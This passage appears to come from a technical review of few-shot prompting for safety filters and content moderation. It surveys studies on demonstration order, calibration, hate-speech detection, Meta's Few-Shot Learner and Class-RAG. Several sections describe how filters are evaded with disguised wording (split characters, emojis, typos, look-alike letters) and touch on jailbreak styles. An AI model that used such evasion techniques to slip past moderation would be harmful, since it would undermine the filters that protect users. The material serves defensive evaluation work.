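Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that always copied a label after an arrow would usually be wrong. The lookup therefore depends on heads in the early layers that detect whether any label has already appeared twice. If none has, the heads that would read the labels put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, and no label gains an advantage. A repeated label produces a signal that lowers the first token's score, which leaves more attention for the labels.

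A simplified version of the paper's formula shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a prompt has N labels, of which n match the new sentence. A matching label has a score of L, a non-matching label has a score of 0, and the first token has a score of S. Ignoring the other tokens, the share of a head's attention that goes to the matching labels is

n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + e^S)

With four labels, two of them matching, and L = 2, the matching labels get about 4% of the attention when the first-token score is 6 and 40% when it is 3. These scores are made up, but the drop of 3 is within the range the researchers measured in three of the strongest heads.

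The gate helps explain why very short prompts worked badly. The model retrieved the correct label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

The heads that attend to the labels favour recent ones. About two dozen other heads cancel this bias by suppressing whichever label came last.

### Tests of the mechanism

Gao and Gao changed one part of a prompt, ran the model on both versions and copied selected numbers that the model had computed in one run into the other. If the answer changed, the change to the prompt had affected it through those numbers. Gao and Gao measured the effect on the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. At a margin of 1, the correct label is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one, and at a margin of 2, it is about 7 times as likely.

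Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reverses the correct answer, and moved Qwen's margin by 7.18. Transferring only the values at the label tokens in nine of the upper layers reproduced 86% of this shift. In a prompt with six demonstrations, the researchers then kept the labels and replaced one sentence with one of the opposite class. This moved the margin by 2.87, and transferring the keys at the label tokens reproduced 2.35 of that. Using a different sentence of the same class moved the margin by only 0.08. The answer therefore depends on each sentence's class and hardly at all on its other details.

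The researchers also disabled groups of heads and, for comparison, equal numbers of random heads from the same layers. Disabling twenty of the heads that read the labels lowered the margin by 0.74, while disabling random heads barely changed it. Disabling the heads that oppose the latest label raised the margin by 1.39, nearly tripling it, but the model then favoured whichever label came last. To test the gate, the researchers added the "repeated label" signal by hand to prompts in which no label repeated, and the share of attention that one strong head gave to the first token fell from 91% to 37%.

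The main parts appeared in all three models, but Llama's gate was much weaker. Llama produced a label on 67% of prompts without a repeat, compared with 10% for Qwen. Qwen was the only model in which disabling the repeat detectors weakened the answer as the account predicts. When the researchers fitted the attention formula to prompts with twelve demonstrations, it overestimated the attention that matching labels received in prompts with eighteen.

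The researchers mostly tested short sentences with two classes, labels of about one token, and up to twelve demonstrations. They found the same parts in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the base model's attention heads still did the lookup in an instruction-trained version of Qwen3-4B. They did not study how models follow written instructions or handle long documents, both of which a guardrail has to do.

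### How far the results agree

The label studies are easier to reconcile if an answer depends on both the demonstrations and the meaning of the label words. Gao and Gao separated the two influences by running each prompt with its natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", and again with the two words swapped. They scored both versions by whether the model followed the demonstrations, which gave a margin for each. Half the sum of the two margins measures the effect of the demonstrations, and half the difference measures the effect of word meaning.

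| Qwen3 base model | Margin, natural labels | Margin, exchanged labels | Part from demonstrations | Part from word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the two influences are almost equal, so when the labels are swapped, its answers favor neither. Both influences grow with model size, but that of the demonstrations grows more, and the 8B model usually follows the demonstrations. To follow swapped labels, larger models need only a different balance between components that small models already have.

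This would also explain why random labels reduce accuracy so little. Right and wrong labels roughly cancel out, so the model relies on the meaning of the words to choose its answer. But without support from the demonstrations, its confidence falls, as Kossen and colleagues observed.

Size cannot fully explain these results. Llama 3.1 8B partly flipped its answers after eight demonstrations, while GPT-3, with about twenty times as many weights, only reached chance after 32. The two models were trained very differently, and none of these studies isolates which difference matters. Researchers also disagree about whether large models can "override" what they learned in training. Wei and colleagues say they can, because most answers flip, while Kossen and colleagues say they cannot do so fully, because the models remain less certain of flipped answers. Both descriptions fit text-davinci-002, whose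 answers mostly flipped, but not completely.

### Order, balance and choice of demonstrations

Reordering the same demonstrations can change a model's results. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tried every order of four film reviews with a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Results still varied widely with 16 demonstrations, and sometimes with larger models.

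They traced much of this to three biases. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of it, and words that were common in its training text. Recency could outweigh frequency. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On a balanced topic dataset, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

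The examples in a filter's prompt can easily become unbalanced. When a new attack appears, the maintainer has several examples of it and may add them all without adding harmless messages. If the filter's model has the frequency bias, it will then flag more messages of every kind, including harmless ones. The maintainer may mistake the extra flags for better detection unless someone also checks the false positive rate.

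Newer models are steadier, but the order and choice of examples still affect their accuracy. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Accuracy varied by a standard deviation of 2.0 points on average when they reordered a set, and 2.3 when they replaced the set but kept the order fixed. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. These standard deviations are not directly comparable with the 39-point difference in the GPT-3 experiment, which is the gap between the best and worst orders.

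A developer can find a good order by testing several on labelled data. In classification, Li and colleagues got over 98% of the best available accuracy by testing 16 to 32 orders. However, their results levelled off only at about 250 labelled examples, far more than anyone has for a new attack. Good orders also did not carry over between two sets of mathematics problems. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that good orders do not carry over between models either, so a team that upgrades the model behind its filter may have to search again. Lu and colleagues chose an order without extra labelled data by having the language model generate artificial test inputs and using its predictions on them.

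### Calibration

The biases that Zhao and colleagues found mostly shift all of a model's scores towards one label. With one prompt, the model could tell positive reviews from negative ones, but it rated so many as positive that the usual threshold of 0.5 worked badly. Raising the threshold to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

Contextual calibration estimates how far a prompt shifts the model toward particular labels, using no labelled data beyond the demonstrations. The developer keeps the demonstrations and replaces the new message with a content-free input, such as "N/A". An unbiased sentiment classifier should give "positive" and "negative" 50% each for this input, but in one example GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. The developer then divides each label's score for a real message by its score for the content-free input and rescales the results to add up to 1.

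Suppose a filter gives a message 0.6 for "unsafe" and 0.4 for "safe", and gives "N/A" 0.7 and 0.3.

| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the message | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Score for "N/A" | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Message score divided by "N/A" score | 0.857 | 1.333 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The filter blocks the message before calibration but allows it afterwards, because it scored the message as more likely unsafe than safe, but gave an empty message in the same prompt an even higher unsafe score.

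With two labels and a fixed prompt, this calculation is the same as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. It does not change how messages are ranked, so it cannot help a filter that ranks attacks below harmless messages. A team with plenty of harmless traffic can set the threshold from that traffic instead. Calibration is more useful when the demonstrations change from one message to the next, because each set can shift the scores differently.

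In the original experiments, which averaged over three content-free inputs, calibration improved accuracy by up to 30 points. It can also introduce errors when the content-free input is not neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task that compares two texts. When "N/A" replaces both texts, the model may treat them as matching and favour one label.

Calibrating a filter with "N/A" creates a further problem. "N/A" is neither positive nor negative as a film review, but it is plainly safe as a message to a chatbot. A good filter should give it a low "unsafe" score, and calibration would correct for that score as if it were a bias. If "N/A" scored 0.1 for "unsafe", calibration would flag every message that scored above 0.1. A set of ordinary borderline messages would probably make a better reference point.

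### When correct demonstrations hurt

Even correct labels and a sensible order do not guarantee that demonstrations help. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film reviews used as demonstrations to change their sentiment, and updated the labels to match. For example, they turned a sentence calling a film wonderful into one beginning "I can't say", and changed its label from positive to negative. They then tested the models on unedited reviews, with 32 demonstrations per prompt.

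| Model (accuracy, %) | No demonstrations | Ordinary demonstrations | Half edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

The two Llama models did far worse with only edited demonstrations than with no demonstrations. The largest recent models barely changed, but the task was so easy that smaller effects would be hard to see. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9% on hard logic problems when the researchers added distracting facts to the demonstrations and shuffled the premises.

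Unfamiliar text alone does not explain the damage, because Llama 3.1 8B still scored 95.1% when Qiu and colleagues replaced all of the reviews with neutral facts. Their interpretation is that a model may learn the reversal of sentiment as part of the rule and apply it to reviews that contain no reversal, but they did not trace this inside the models.

The position of the edited demonstrations also mattered, but its effect varied by model. With 28 of the 32 demonstrations edited, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% when the edited ones came last and 72.9% when their positions were random. Llama 3.1 8B did worst when the edited ones came first.

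Filter maintainers have good reason to collect tricky examples, such as a harmless question that quotes an attack, or an attack phrased as a polite question. These results suggest that a prompt containing only such examples could make a small filter worse at classifying ordinary messages. Including some ordinary examples should reduce the risk, since the losses were small when half the demonstrations were unedited.

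### What this implies for new attacks

None of these experiments used jailbreaks or prompt injections, so applying their results to attacks is an inference. If a filter uses its demonstrations the way Gao and Gao describe, they can help only when the model already represents the class of the new message, because the lookup compares that class with the stored keys. More labelled examples of a new attack would therefore not help if the model computes nothing that distinguishes the attack from harmless text.

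In their experiments, the small models never learned to sort words by their third letter or by parity, however many demonstrations they saw, and the researchers could find no simple internal signal for either property. When they wrote the missing class into the model by hand on such prompts, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. They acknowledge that the link between a missing signal and a failure to learn is only a correlation.

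The private-message experiment shows why models can sometimes handle a new category. The models had never seen the two authors' messages, but they had presumably learned to represent features of writing style, so the demonstrations only had to connect those features to a name. Many new jailbreaks may be similar. If a model already represents requests to play an unrestricted character, a few examples can tie that feature to "unsafe", and the filter may then catch the same trick when it is used with a different forbidden question.

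An attack written in an unfamiliar code would be harder to classify. The model may represent that the text is encoded but not the request it contains. Labelled examples could then teach it to flag all encoded text, including harmless puzzles, but not to separate dangerous requests from innocent ones. Unlike a guardrail that outputs a single token, a model that can write out its reasoning might decode the message before judging it.

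Gao and Gao suggest checking whether the model represents the class internally before writing a few-shot prompt. A developer could do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. But the probe needs labelled examples too. If it is trained on only a few near-identical attacks, it could learn a shortcut, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the model recognizes the technique.

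## Detecting hate speech and other harmful posts from a few examples

Few-shot filters can detect hate speech more easily than new jailbreaks. Language models are trained on a great deal of abusive text, so they probably represent the category already, and the examples mainly need to show which posts a platform prohibits. But posters adapt by misspelling slurs, substituting emojis and moving to topics the filter has no examples of.

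### GPT-3 on racist and sexist comments

Chiu, Collins and Alexander (2021), in *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3*, had GPT-3 label comments from ETHOS, a dataset of 998 YouTube and Reddit comments rated by crowd workers. They selected 60 racist comments, 60 sexist ones and 120 harmless ones. They counted a comment as racist or sexist only if at least half of the raters agreed, which excluded 60 of 136 candidates for racism and 90 of 174 for sexism, probably including many of the hardest cases.

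The simplest prompt quoted a comment and asked whether it was sexist (or racist), yes or no. A second version first quoted one other comment and stated that it was sexist. A third listed three labelled comments, two sexist and one not, and left the new comment's label blank. The most successful prompt had one example per category:

```
'[a comment demeaning women]': sexist.
'[a comment abusing people for their race]': racist.
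'[a friendly comment about a video]': neither.
'[the comment to classify]':
```

The table gives error rates worked out from the paper's counts.

| Prompt (%) | Racist comments caught | Harmless comments called racist | Sexist comments caught | Harmless comments called sexist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 59.5 | 43.4 | 78.9 | 69.2 |
| Question and one example | 61.8 | 51.4 | 57.9 | 47.6 |
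| Three examples, one type of hate | 73.6 | 44.9 | 62.5 | 22.2 |
| One example per category | 94.3 | 22.5 | 78.8 | 12.5 |
| The same, with an instruction | 80.7 | 17.6 | 50.0 | 5.8 |

Overall accuracy was 56% with no examples, 55% with one and 67% with three of one type. With one example per category, it averaged 83% for racism and 85% for sexism, but the mix of test comments also changed. Half the comments were hateful in the first three rows, so guessing would score 50%, while two thirds were harmless in the last two rows, so a filter that flagged nothing would score 67%. On an evenly split sample, the rates in the fourth row would give 86% for racism and 83% for sexism, which is still higher than in the first three rows.

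Adding examples to the prompt improved GPT-3's classification of sexist comments only by reducing false alarms. GPT-3 caught 79% of the sexist comments with or without examples, but with examples it stopped calling most harmless comments sexist.

The scoring was also lenient. GPT-3 could write anything after the colon, and it gave 143 different answers, including "hypocritical" and "vegan". Calling a harmless comment "transphobic" counted as correct in both the racism and the sexism scores, because the answer named neither. GPT-3 chose exactly the right category only 65% of the time. Telling it to use only the three labels raised this to 71%, but it then missed half of the sexist comments.

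Chiu and colleagues repeated the test with ten different sets of three examples. Accuracy on racism ranged from 72% to 91%, and the share of harmless comments labeled racist ranged from 10% to 41%. In the worst set, the "racist" example was an angry comment about a white terrorist who had killed more than 50 people, which may have led GPT-3 to treat angry comments in general as racist. Adding the instruction to the prompt lowered accuracy with the best set from 91% to 72%, which made it the worst of the ten. A maintainer who finds good examples may therefore have to test them again after rewording the prompt.

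### From a balanced sample to live traffic

A balanced sample does not show the effect of the base rate. If one comment in a thousand were racist, only about one flag in 240 would be correct at the rates in the fourth row.

The sample is also too small to measure the rates precisely. With 60 sexist comments, the margin of error on a recall of 79% is about 10 points either way. Using ten sets of examples shows how much the choice of examples matters, but it adds almost no new comments to the test.

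Chiu and colleagues drew the harmless comments at random, but the difficult cases for a moderator are harmless posts that resemble hate speech, such as one that quotes a slur to object to it. GPT-3 mislabelled one such comment, which urged transgender people to protect each other, as transphobic. Chiu and colleagues suspect that it reacted to the identity term and ignored the context.

They also tried a simple form of evasion, misspelling or censoring the profanity in 61 hateful comments. This changed GPT-3's classification of only six, including two that it had previously missed and now flagged. But they used the prompt without examples, which was barely better than guessing, so the test is weak evidence of how well a working filter would resist this kind of evasion.

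### Meta's Few-Shot Learner

In December 2021, Meta announced that it had deployed a few-shot system, Few-Shot Learner, on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) says that news events create new kinds of harmful posts and that people look for new wording to get past the filters, but collecting and labelling enough examples for a new classifier usually takes months. The company said that Few-Shot Learner could adapt within weeks.

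Meta trained the system in three stages:

1. It learned general language from billions of examples.
2. It trained on posts that Meta had labelled over the years, both ones that broke the rules and borderline ones.
3. It trained on condensed text explaining a new policy.

Developers can then use the system in three ways. They can give it only a description of the policy, similar to the written rules given to later chatbot guardrails. They can add fewer than 50 labelled posts as demonstrations, or they can fine-tune the system on a small number of examples. The system works in more than 100 languages, and its input can include a post's images and links as well as its text.

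The system treats classification as entailment, the kind of task in RTE, where a model judges whether one statement follows from another. The model reads a post followed by the sentence "This is hate speech" and judges whether that sentence follows from the post, instead of learning that an abstract label, such as class 1, means hate speech. Meta's example is a post whose writer professes love for an ethnic group, then claims to have been joking and wishes the whole group dead.

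Wang, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner*, tested the idea on RoBERTa-large, a model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. They first trained it on existing entailment data. For each new task they wrote a sentence describing the label, paired it with every example, and fine-tuned the model on eight examples per class. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a new output layer from those few examples, but this method reuses one that already separates "follows" from "does not follow". Tasks with several labels run more slowly because each label needs a separate pass through the model.

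| Method, on hateful tweets | Examples per class | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commoner label | – | 66.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8 | 70.0 |
| Entailment, without the first training stage | 8 | 71.2 |
| Entailment | 8 | 76.6 |
| Entailment | Full training set of 3,000 tweets | 95.1 |

Most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from the earlier entailment training. The model still performed far worse with sixteen tweets in total than with 3,000. The wording of the label affected accuracy about as much as the change from ordinary fine-tuning to this method. Accuracy was 76.6% with "It is hate speech" and 83.2% with "This tweet contains offensive words". With the unrelated sentence "It is peace and love", it was still 74.3%.

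Meta's post reports that the method beat other few-shot methods by 12% on average and by up to 55%. The average comes from 18 public language tasks, most of which are unrelated to moderation. The training and test examples for each task came from the same dataset, and nobody rewrote the test posts to evade the model. The experiments used a small text-only model with fine-tuning, whereas Meta describes the deployed system as a large model for text and images that can work without fine-tuning. The benchmark gains support the entailment idea but do not show how well the deployed system works on Facebook.

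There is much less evidence for the deployed system. Meta tried it on posts that discourage COVID-19 vaccination and posts that come close to inciting violence, such as "Does that guy need all of his teeth?" Its A/B tests compared prevalence, the share of views that go to harmful posts, before and after the launch. Meta says prevalence fell but gives no figures. It also gives no false positive rate, which matters because a filter can lower prevalence just by removing more posts of every kind.

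Meta's announcement for general readers, *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content*, includes a chart of falling hate speech prevalence. The announcement attributes the fall to the new system, the Few-Shot Learner, together with existing classifiers, other technical improvements and changes to the News Feed, so the chart doesn't show how much the Few-Shot Learner contributed.

### Filters that users can steer

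Meta built its system to enforce one company's policies. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, wanted users to be able to adjust their own filters by adding examples to a prompt. They used the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B to detect toxic comments, spam text messages and negative film reviews, which stood in for posts that a user might find upsetting.

Their baseline was BERT, which they fine-tuned separately on thousands of examples for each task. Its F1 averaged 0.959. Llama reached 0.967 with at most 128 randomly chosen demonstrations in the prompt. The researchers tried several numbers of demonstrations and reported each model's best result, which favours Llama slightly, so the two are best treated as equal.

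Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) note in *From Specialization to Generalization* that earlier studies of hate speech also found only marginal gains from prompting large models. Edman et al. instead fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on 36 English hate speech datasets, which improved its performance on other domains and languages. Fine-tuning of this kind needs plenty of labelled data, so it suits established categories but not new tricks.

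Zhang and colleagues tested three adjustments that a user might make, starting with blocking a new category. They removed all toxic comments from the demonstrations, leaving spam and film reviews, then added between zero and eight toxic ones. One or two made a large difference when the prompt contained few other examples. But with enough other examples, the filter blocked over 98% of toxic comments even when the prompt contained no toxic ones. Llama could evidently already recognize toxic comments as harmful, so the experiment is weak evidence that one example can teach a filter something new.

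Unblocking a category was harder, because the user's examples then contradict how the model already classifies such text. One or two toxic comments labelled "benign" were enough in a short prompt, but their effect faded as the number of spam and review examples grew. With eight relabelled comments and a written definition saying that toxic text was acceptable, the filter let through about 99% of toxic comments, even when the prompt included 128 other examples. Its performance on spam and negative reviews did not drop.

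The third adjustment was to block rewrites of a particular post. Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful texts from each dataset and edited them randomly at five strengths. With 196 ordinary demonstrations and no copy of the text in the prompt, the filter caught 93% of the most heavily edited toxic comments and 85% of the most heavily edited negative reviews. Adding the original and one edited version raised both rates above 99%. Adding more edited versions did not always help. With four edited versions of a spam message in the prompt, detection of the most heavily edited ones fell below 90%, perhaps because the versions had little in common.

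The same program made the edits for both the demonstrations and the test variants, and it was not designed to evade detection. The success rate counts only harmful texts, so a filter that blocked anything resembling the original, including a reply that quoted it, would score just as well.

### Posts from Mastodon

Zhang and colleagues then moved from benchmarks to 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon, which they labelled by hand. Each prompt for these posts contained 48 demonstrations.

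| Demonstrations | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the public datasets | 88.3 | 20.3 | 0.795 |
| From Mastodon | 83.6 | 22.4 | 0.770 |
| From Mastodon, with reasons | 80.0 | 1.9 | 0.875 |

F1 was 0.887 on the benchmarks with demonstrations from the public datasets. Surprisingly, demonstrations from Mastodon itself made the result slightly worse. The researchers blame the ambiguity of real posts, about a third of which fit more than one label. For example, an enthusiastic comment about a television show can contain profanity.

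They then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, write a reason for each demonstration's label. False positives fell by more than 90%, but the change also made the filter miss a few posts. However, the new format also had the filter write a reason for its own verdict before giving it, so the improvement could come from the reasons in the demonstrations, the filter's own reasoning, or both. Writing a reason also makes the filter produce much more text per post than one that answers in a single token.

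These figures also depend on how they selected the posts. Most Mastodon posts are harmless, so they ran an earlier version of the filter on 15,000 posts and took 1,500 that it flagged and 1,500 that it passed. Flagged posts therefore make up half the sample but only 16% of the original 15,000, which inflates both recall and the false positive rate. If the filter in the first row flagged roughly the same posts as the earlier version, its recall on the original mix would be about 60% and its false positive rate about 5%. Most of the harmful posts it missed were among the many that nobody labelled.

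### Categories missing from the examples

In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) studied posts that advertise illegal goods and services, such as drugs, weapons and forged documents. Their data, mostly in Chinese, came from Twitter and from search results that advertisers had manipulated. They used Mistral 7B, another open model, to compare prompting with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

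| Method | Labelled posts | F1 | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 280 | 0.854 | 30.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 4,480 | 0.952 | 8.2 |
| Prompting | 200 per prompt | 0.943 | 5.8 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting needs 22 times fewer labelled examples. But for each new post, their filter chose the 200 most similar examples from a labelled training set of 4,480, so different posts could draw on different examples. The comparison shows that a prompt can replace fine-tuning when there is a large labelled collection to search, but not that 200 labelled posts would be enough. The moderation system Class-RAG also builds on the approach of choosing similar examples for each new post.

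They also tested whether labels matter on a real moderation task. With 32 demonstrations, removing the labels raised the false positive rate from 8% to 42%. Replacing "benign" and "illicit" with 0 and 1, or swapping the two words, worked poorly with fewer than 16 demonstrations but about as well as the ordinary labels with 32 or more. A filter can therefore use neutral labels such as 0 and 1, but not when its maintainer has only a few examples.

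To test unseen categories, the researchers put 64 randomly chosen demonstrations in each prompt, half of them harmless, and left out one illegal category at a time. All the test posts came from the missing category, so the figures below are recall. The table shows eight of the twelve categories.

| Category (recall, %) | No demonstrations | Other categories only | Target category included |
|---|---|---|---|
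| Drugs | 91.0 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
| Data theft | 69.2 | 92.3 | 95.7 |
| Fraud | 51.2 | 87.8 | 93.8 |
| Weapons | 66.0 | 79.3 | 93.9 |
| Gambling | 59.9 | 67.1 | 80.4 |
| Surrogacy | 75.0 | 76.4 | 98.8 |
| Money laundering | 84.9 | 76.0 | 91.2 |
| Illegal marketing | 72.6 | 62.7 | 91.8 |

For seven of the twelve categories, leaving a category's own examples out of the prompt lowered performance by less than six points. Examples of other crimes raised recall on fraud from about half to 88%. They hardly helped on surrogacy, perhaps because an advertisement for surrogate mothers has little in common with one for guns or stolen data, and the other examples don't show that the researchers count it as illicit. For money laundering, illegal marketing and pornography, examples from other categories gave worse results than no examples at all. Including only other offences in the prompt can apparently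 narrow what the model flags.

Part of the gain elsewhere may come from the model flagging more posts in general. It wrongly flagged 12% of harmless posts with no demonstrations and 16% with the usual mixture. The model had also surely read about gambling and fraud in training, even when the prompt contained no examples of them. Generalizing to such categories is easier than recognizing a technique that nobody had used when the model was trained.

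The researchers also compared their filter with two other classifiers on a balanced mix of posts from both platforms. It scored 92.6%, against 83.4% for a classifier built for Twitter and 73.3% for one built for search results. Their labelled collection contained posts from both platforms, while each of the other classifiers was built for only one, yet they describe the result as generalization without adaptation. On unfiltered Twitter posts, the prompted filter had 92.4% recall and 68.7% precision, so nearly a third of its flags were wrong. Wu and colleagues recommend using it to find candidates for human review.

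### Disguised wording

In the illicit promotion study, Wu and colleagues examined the Twitter posts that only their prompted filter had flagged and judged 61.8% of them clearly illicit or borderline, compared with 45.7% of the posts that only the Twitter classifier had flagged. Many of the posts flagged only by their filter used indirect or unusual phrasing. This suggests that the filter catches some disguised advertisements that the classifier misses. However, the study did not test disguised wording directly, and these figures do not show how many such advertisements got past both.

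In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) took about 2,500 toxic Chinese sentences and disguised the offensive words using eight methods common among Chinese internet users. These included splitting a character into its parts, replacing words with the first letters of their pronunciation, and substituting emojis. They then gave GPT-4o-mini ten examples of each disguise, either in the prompt with short explanations or through fine-tuning.

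| GPT-4o-mini (%) | No examples | Ten in the prompt | Fine-tuned on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split characters detected | 59.0 | 87.1 | 98.1 |
| First letters detected | 50.5 | 92.5 | 98.6 |
| Emojis detected | 73.5 | 88.4 | 95.1 |
| Harmless sentences flagged | 2.7 | 4.0 | 30.6 |

Fine-tuning detected more of the disguised sentences but flagged nearly a third of the harmless ones, and using 40 examples instead of 10 did not fix this. Putting the examples in the prompt instead gave most of the improvement in detection with few extra false alarms.

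Even with examples in the prompt, the model often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Native speakers found that it had misread 73% of the split-character cases they checked, 60% of the first-letter cases and 30% of the emoji cases. In one case it read a split-up "monkey" as "dog". It seems to have learned partly to treat disguised text as suspicious. The false alarm rates come from ordinary harmless sentences, so they don't show how often the prompted filter flags harmless posts written in the same playful style. The fine-tuned model flagged at least one such post, an emoji-filled message admiring someone who runs five kilometres a day.

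## Fetching similar examples for each input

Most demonstrations in a fixed prompt have little to do with any given message. The filter for illicit promotions avoided this by searching a labelled collection for examples similar to each post. Such a collection, known as a retrieval library, can grow far beyond what fits in a prompt. But a stored example only helps if the search finds it, so the filter depends on how the search measures similarity.

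### How Class-RAG works

In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a filter of this kind developed at Meta. They tested it by having it classify requests to image generators as safe or unsafe. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the general technique of fetching text from a database and adding it to a language model's prompt.

The main library holds 7,050 example requests, about half of them unsafe. Each has a label, a larger model's short explanation of that label, and an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists.

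For each new request, the system goes through five steps:

1. An embedding model turns the request into an embedding x.
2. A search program looks for stored examples whose embeddings e are close to x. The distance is √((x₁ − e₁)² + (x₂ − e₂)² + …), as between two points on a map but with many more coordinates.
3. The program fetches the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, with their explanations.
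4. The system puts these four examples and the new request into a prompt for a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights.
5. The model computes probabilities for the first token of its answer, and the system uses the probability of "unsafe" as the score.

A shortened prompt might look like this (the texts are invented):

```
Unsafe example 1: a gang smashing shop windows at night
Assessment: unsafe. The text describes vandalism.
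Unsafe example 2: a man throwing a brick at a parked car
Assessment: unsafe. The text describes damage to property.
Safe example 1: a man cleaning shop windows at night
Assessment: safe. The text describes ordinary work.
Safe example 2: a crowd waiting outside a shop
Assessment: safe. The text describes an everyday scene.
```

Text to assess: a crowd kicking in a shop door
Assessment:
```

Fetching two examples of each kind keeps the labels balanced, which avoids the bias towards frequent labels seen in GPT-3. Because the counts are always equal, the classifier cannot rely on the number of unsafe neighbours and has to identify which of the four examples resemble the request in ways relevant to its safety.

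Chen and colleagues trained the classifier on about 61,000 requests, each with its own four fetched examples. It learned to give the label first, then cite the relevant examples and explain its reasoning. In use, it stops after the label, so the reasoning adds no delay.

### Why adding an example changes decisions

Fine-tuning teaches the classifier how to use fetched examples, but the examples stay outside its weights. When a new kind of unsafe request appears, a maintainer can add an example of it to the library, and the system computes the example's embedding and indexes it. The classifier then receives the new example alongside similar requests. Chen and colleagues estimate that such a change takes minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

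Adding an unsafe example affects only nearby requests. Suppose a prompt includes the two unsafe examples nearest to the request, at distances of 0.5 and 0.8. A new example at 0.6 would replace the farther one, while a new example at 0.9 would not be included. Unrelated requests therefore keep exactly the same scores, unlike after fine-tuning or editing a fixed prompt. But a variant of the attack also keeps its old score if it is too far from the new example.

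### Disguised requests

The training and test requests came from CoPro, a dataset that Liu, Khakzar and colleagues introduced in *Latent Guard* (2024). They had a language model write unsafe requests about hundreds of harmful concepts, then rewrite each request to make it safe. For example, "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed".

Chen and colleagues disguised the test requests in eight ways, such as adding typos or replacing letters with similar-looking characters. They compared Class-RAG with the same Llama 3 model fine-tuned without retrieval. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for some of the disguises.

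| Test requests (AUPRC) | In-distribution, no retrieval | In-distribution, Class-RAG | Out-of-distribution, no retrieval | Out-of-distribution, Class-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similar-looking characters | 0.697 | 0.805 | 0.709 | 0.780 |
| Typos | 0.811 | 0.877 | 0.825 | 0.839 |
| Split words | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.874 |
| Merged words | 0.905 | 0.927 | 0.917 | 0.895 |
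| Average of all nine versions | 0.908 | 0.938 | 0.915 | 0.920 |

Retrieval raised the in-distribution average by 0.030 but the out-of-distribution average by only 0.005, and it worsened out-of-distribution results for split and merged words. The paper does not define its out-of-distribution test, but it probably uses the 145 concepts that Liu and colleagues kept out of their training data. If so, the library had no examples of those concepts, and the search could fetch only looser matches.

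Some of the gain may not come from retrieval. Chen and colleagues trained Class-RAG to give reasons as well as labels, but trained the comparison model to give only labels. The comparison model's prompt also contained a list of harm categories instead of examples.

The perfect scores on unaltered requests are also suspicious. One training example, a sentence about a surgeon guiding a scalpel, is labelled unsafe. The four examples fetched for it are almost the same sentence, yet two are labelled unsafe and two safe. A person could hardly reproduce these labels from the text. A model that reproduces them may have learned slight differences in style between the original requests and their rewrites. This shortcut would also work on new concepts if the same process produced those requests.

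### Examples from a new source

Chen and colleagues then tried I2P++, a dataset that combines two very different kinds of text. The unsafe part consists of 4,703 requests that people had typed into the image generator Stable Diffusion. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected these for *Safe Latent Diffusion* by searching an online gallery for images related to hate, violence and similar themes. They chose the requests based on the images, not the wording, and a toxicity detector flagged only 1.5% of the texts. The safe part consists of about 25,000 photo captions, all of which Chen and colleagues assumed to be harmless.

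They set aside 30% each of I2P++ and a smaller dataset, Unsafe Diffusion, as a source of new library examples, and tested on the rest. The classifier stayed the same throughout.

| Examples added to the library | I2P++, unaltered (AUPRC) | I2P++, average with disguises | Unsafe Diffusion, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
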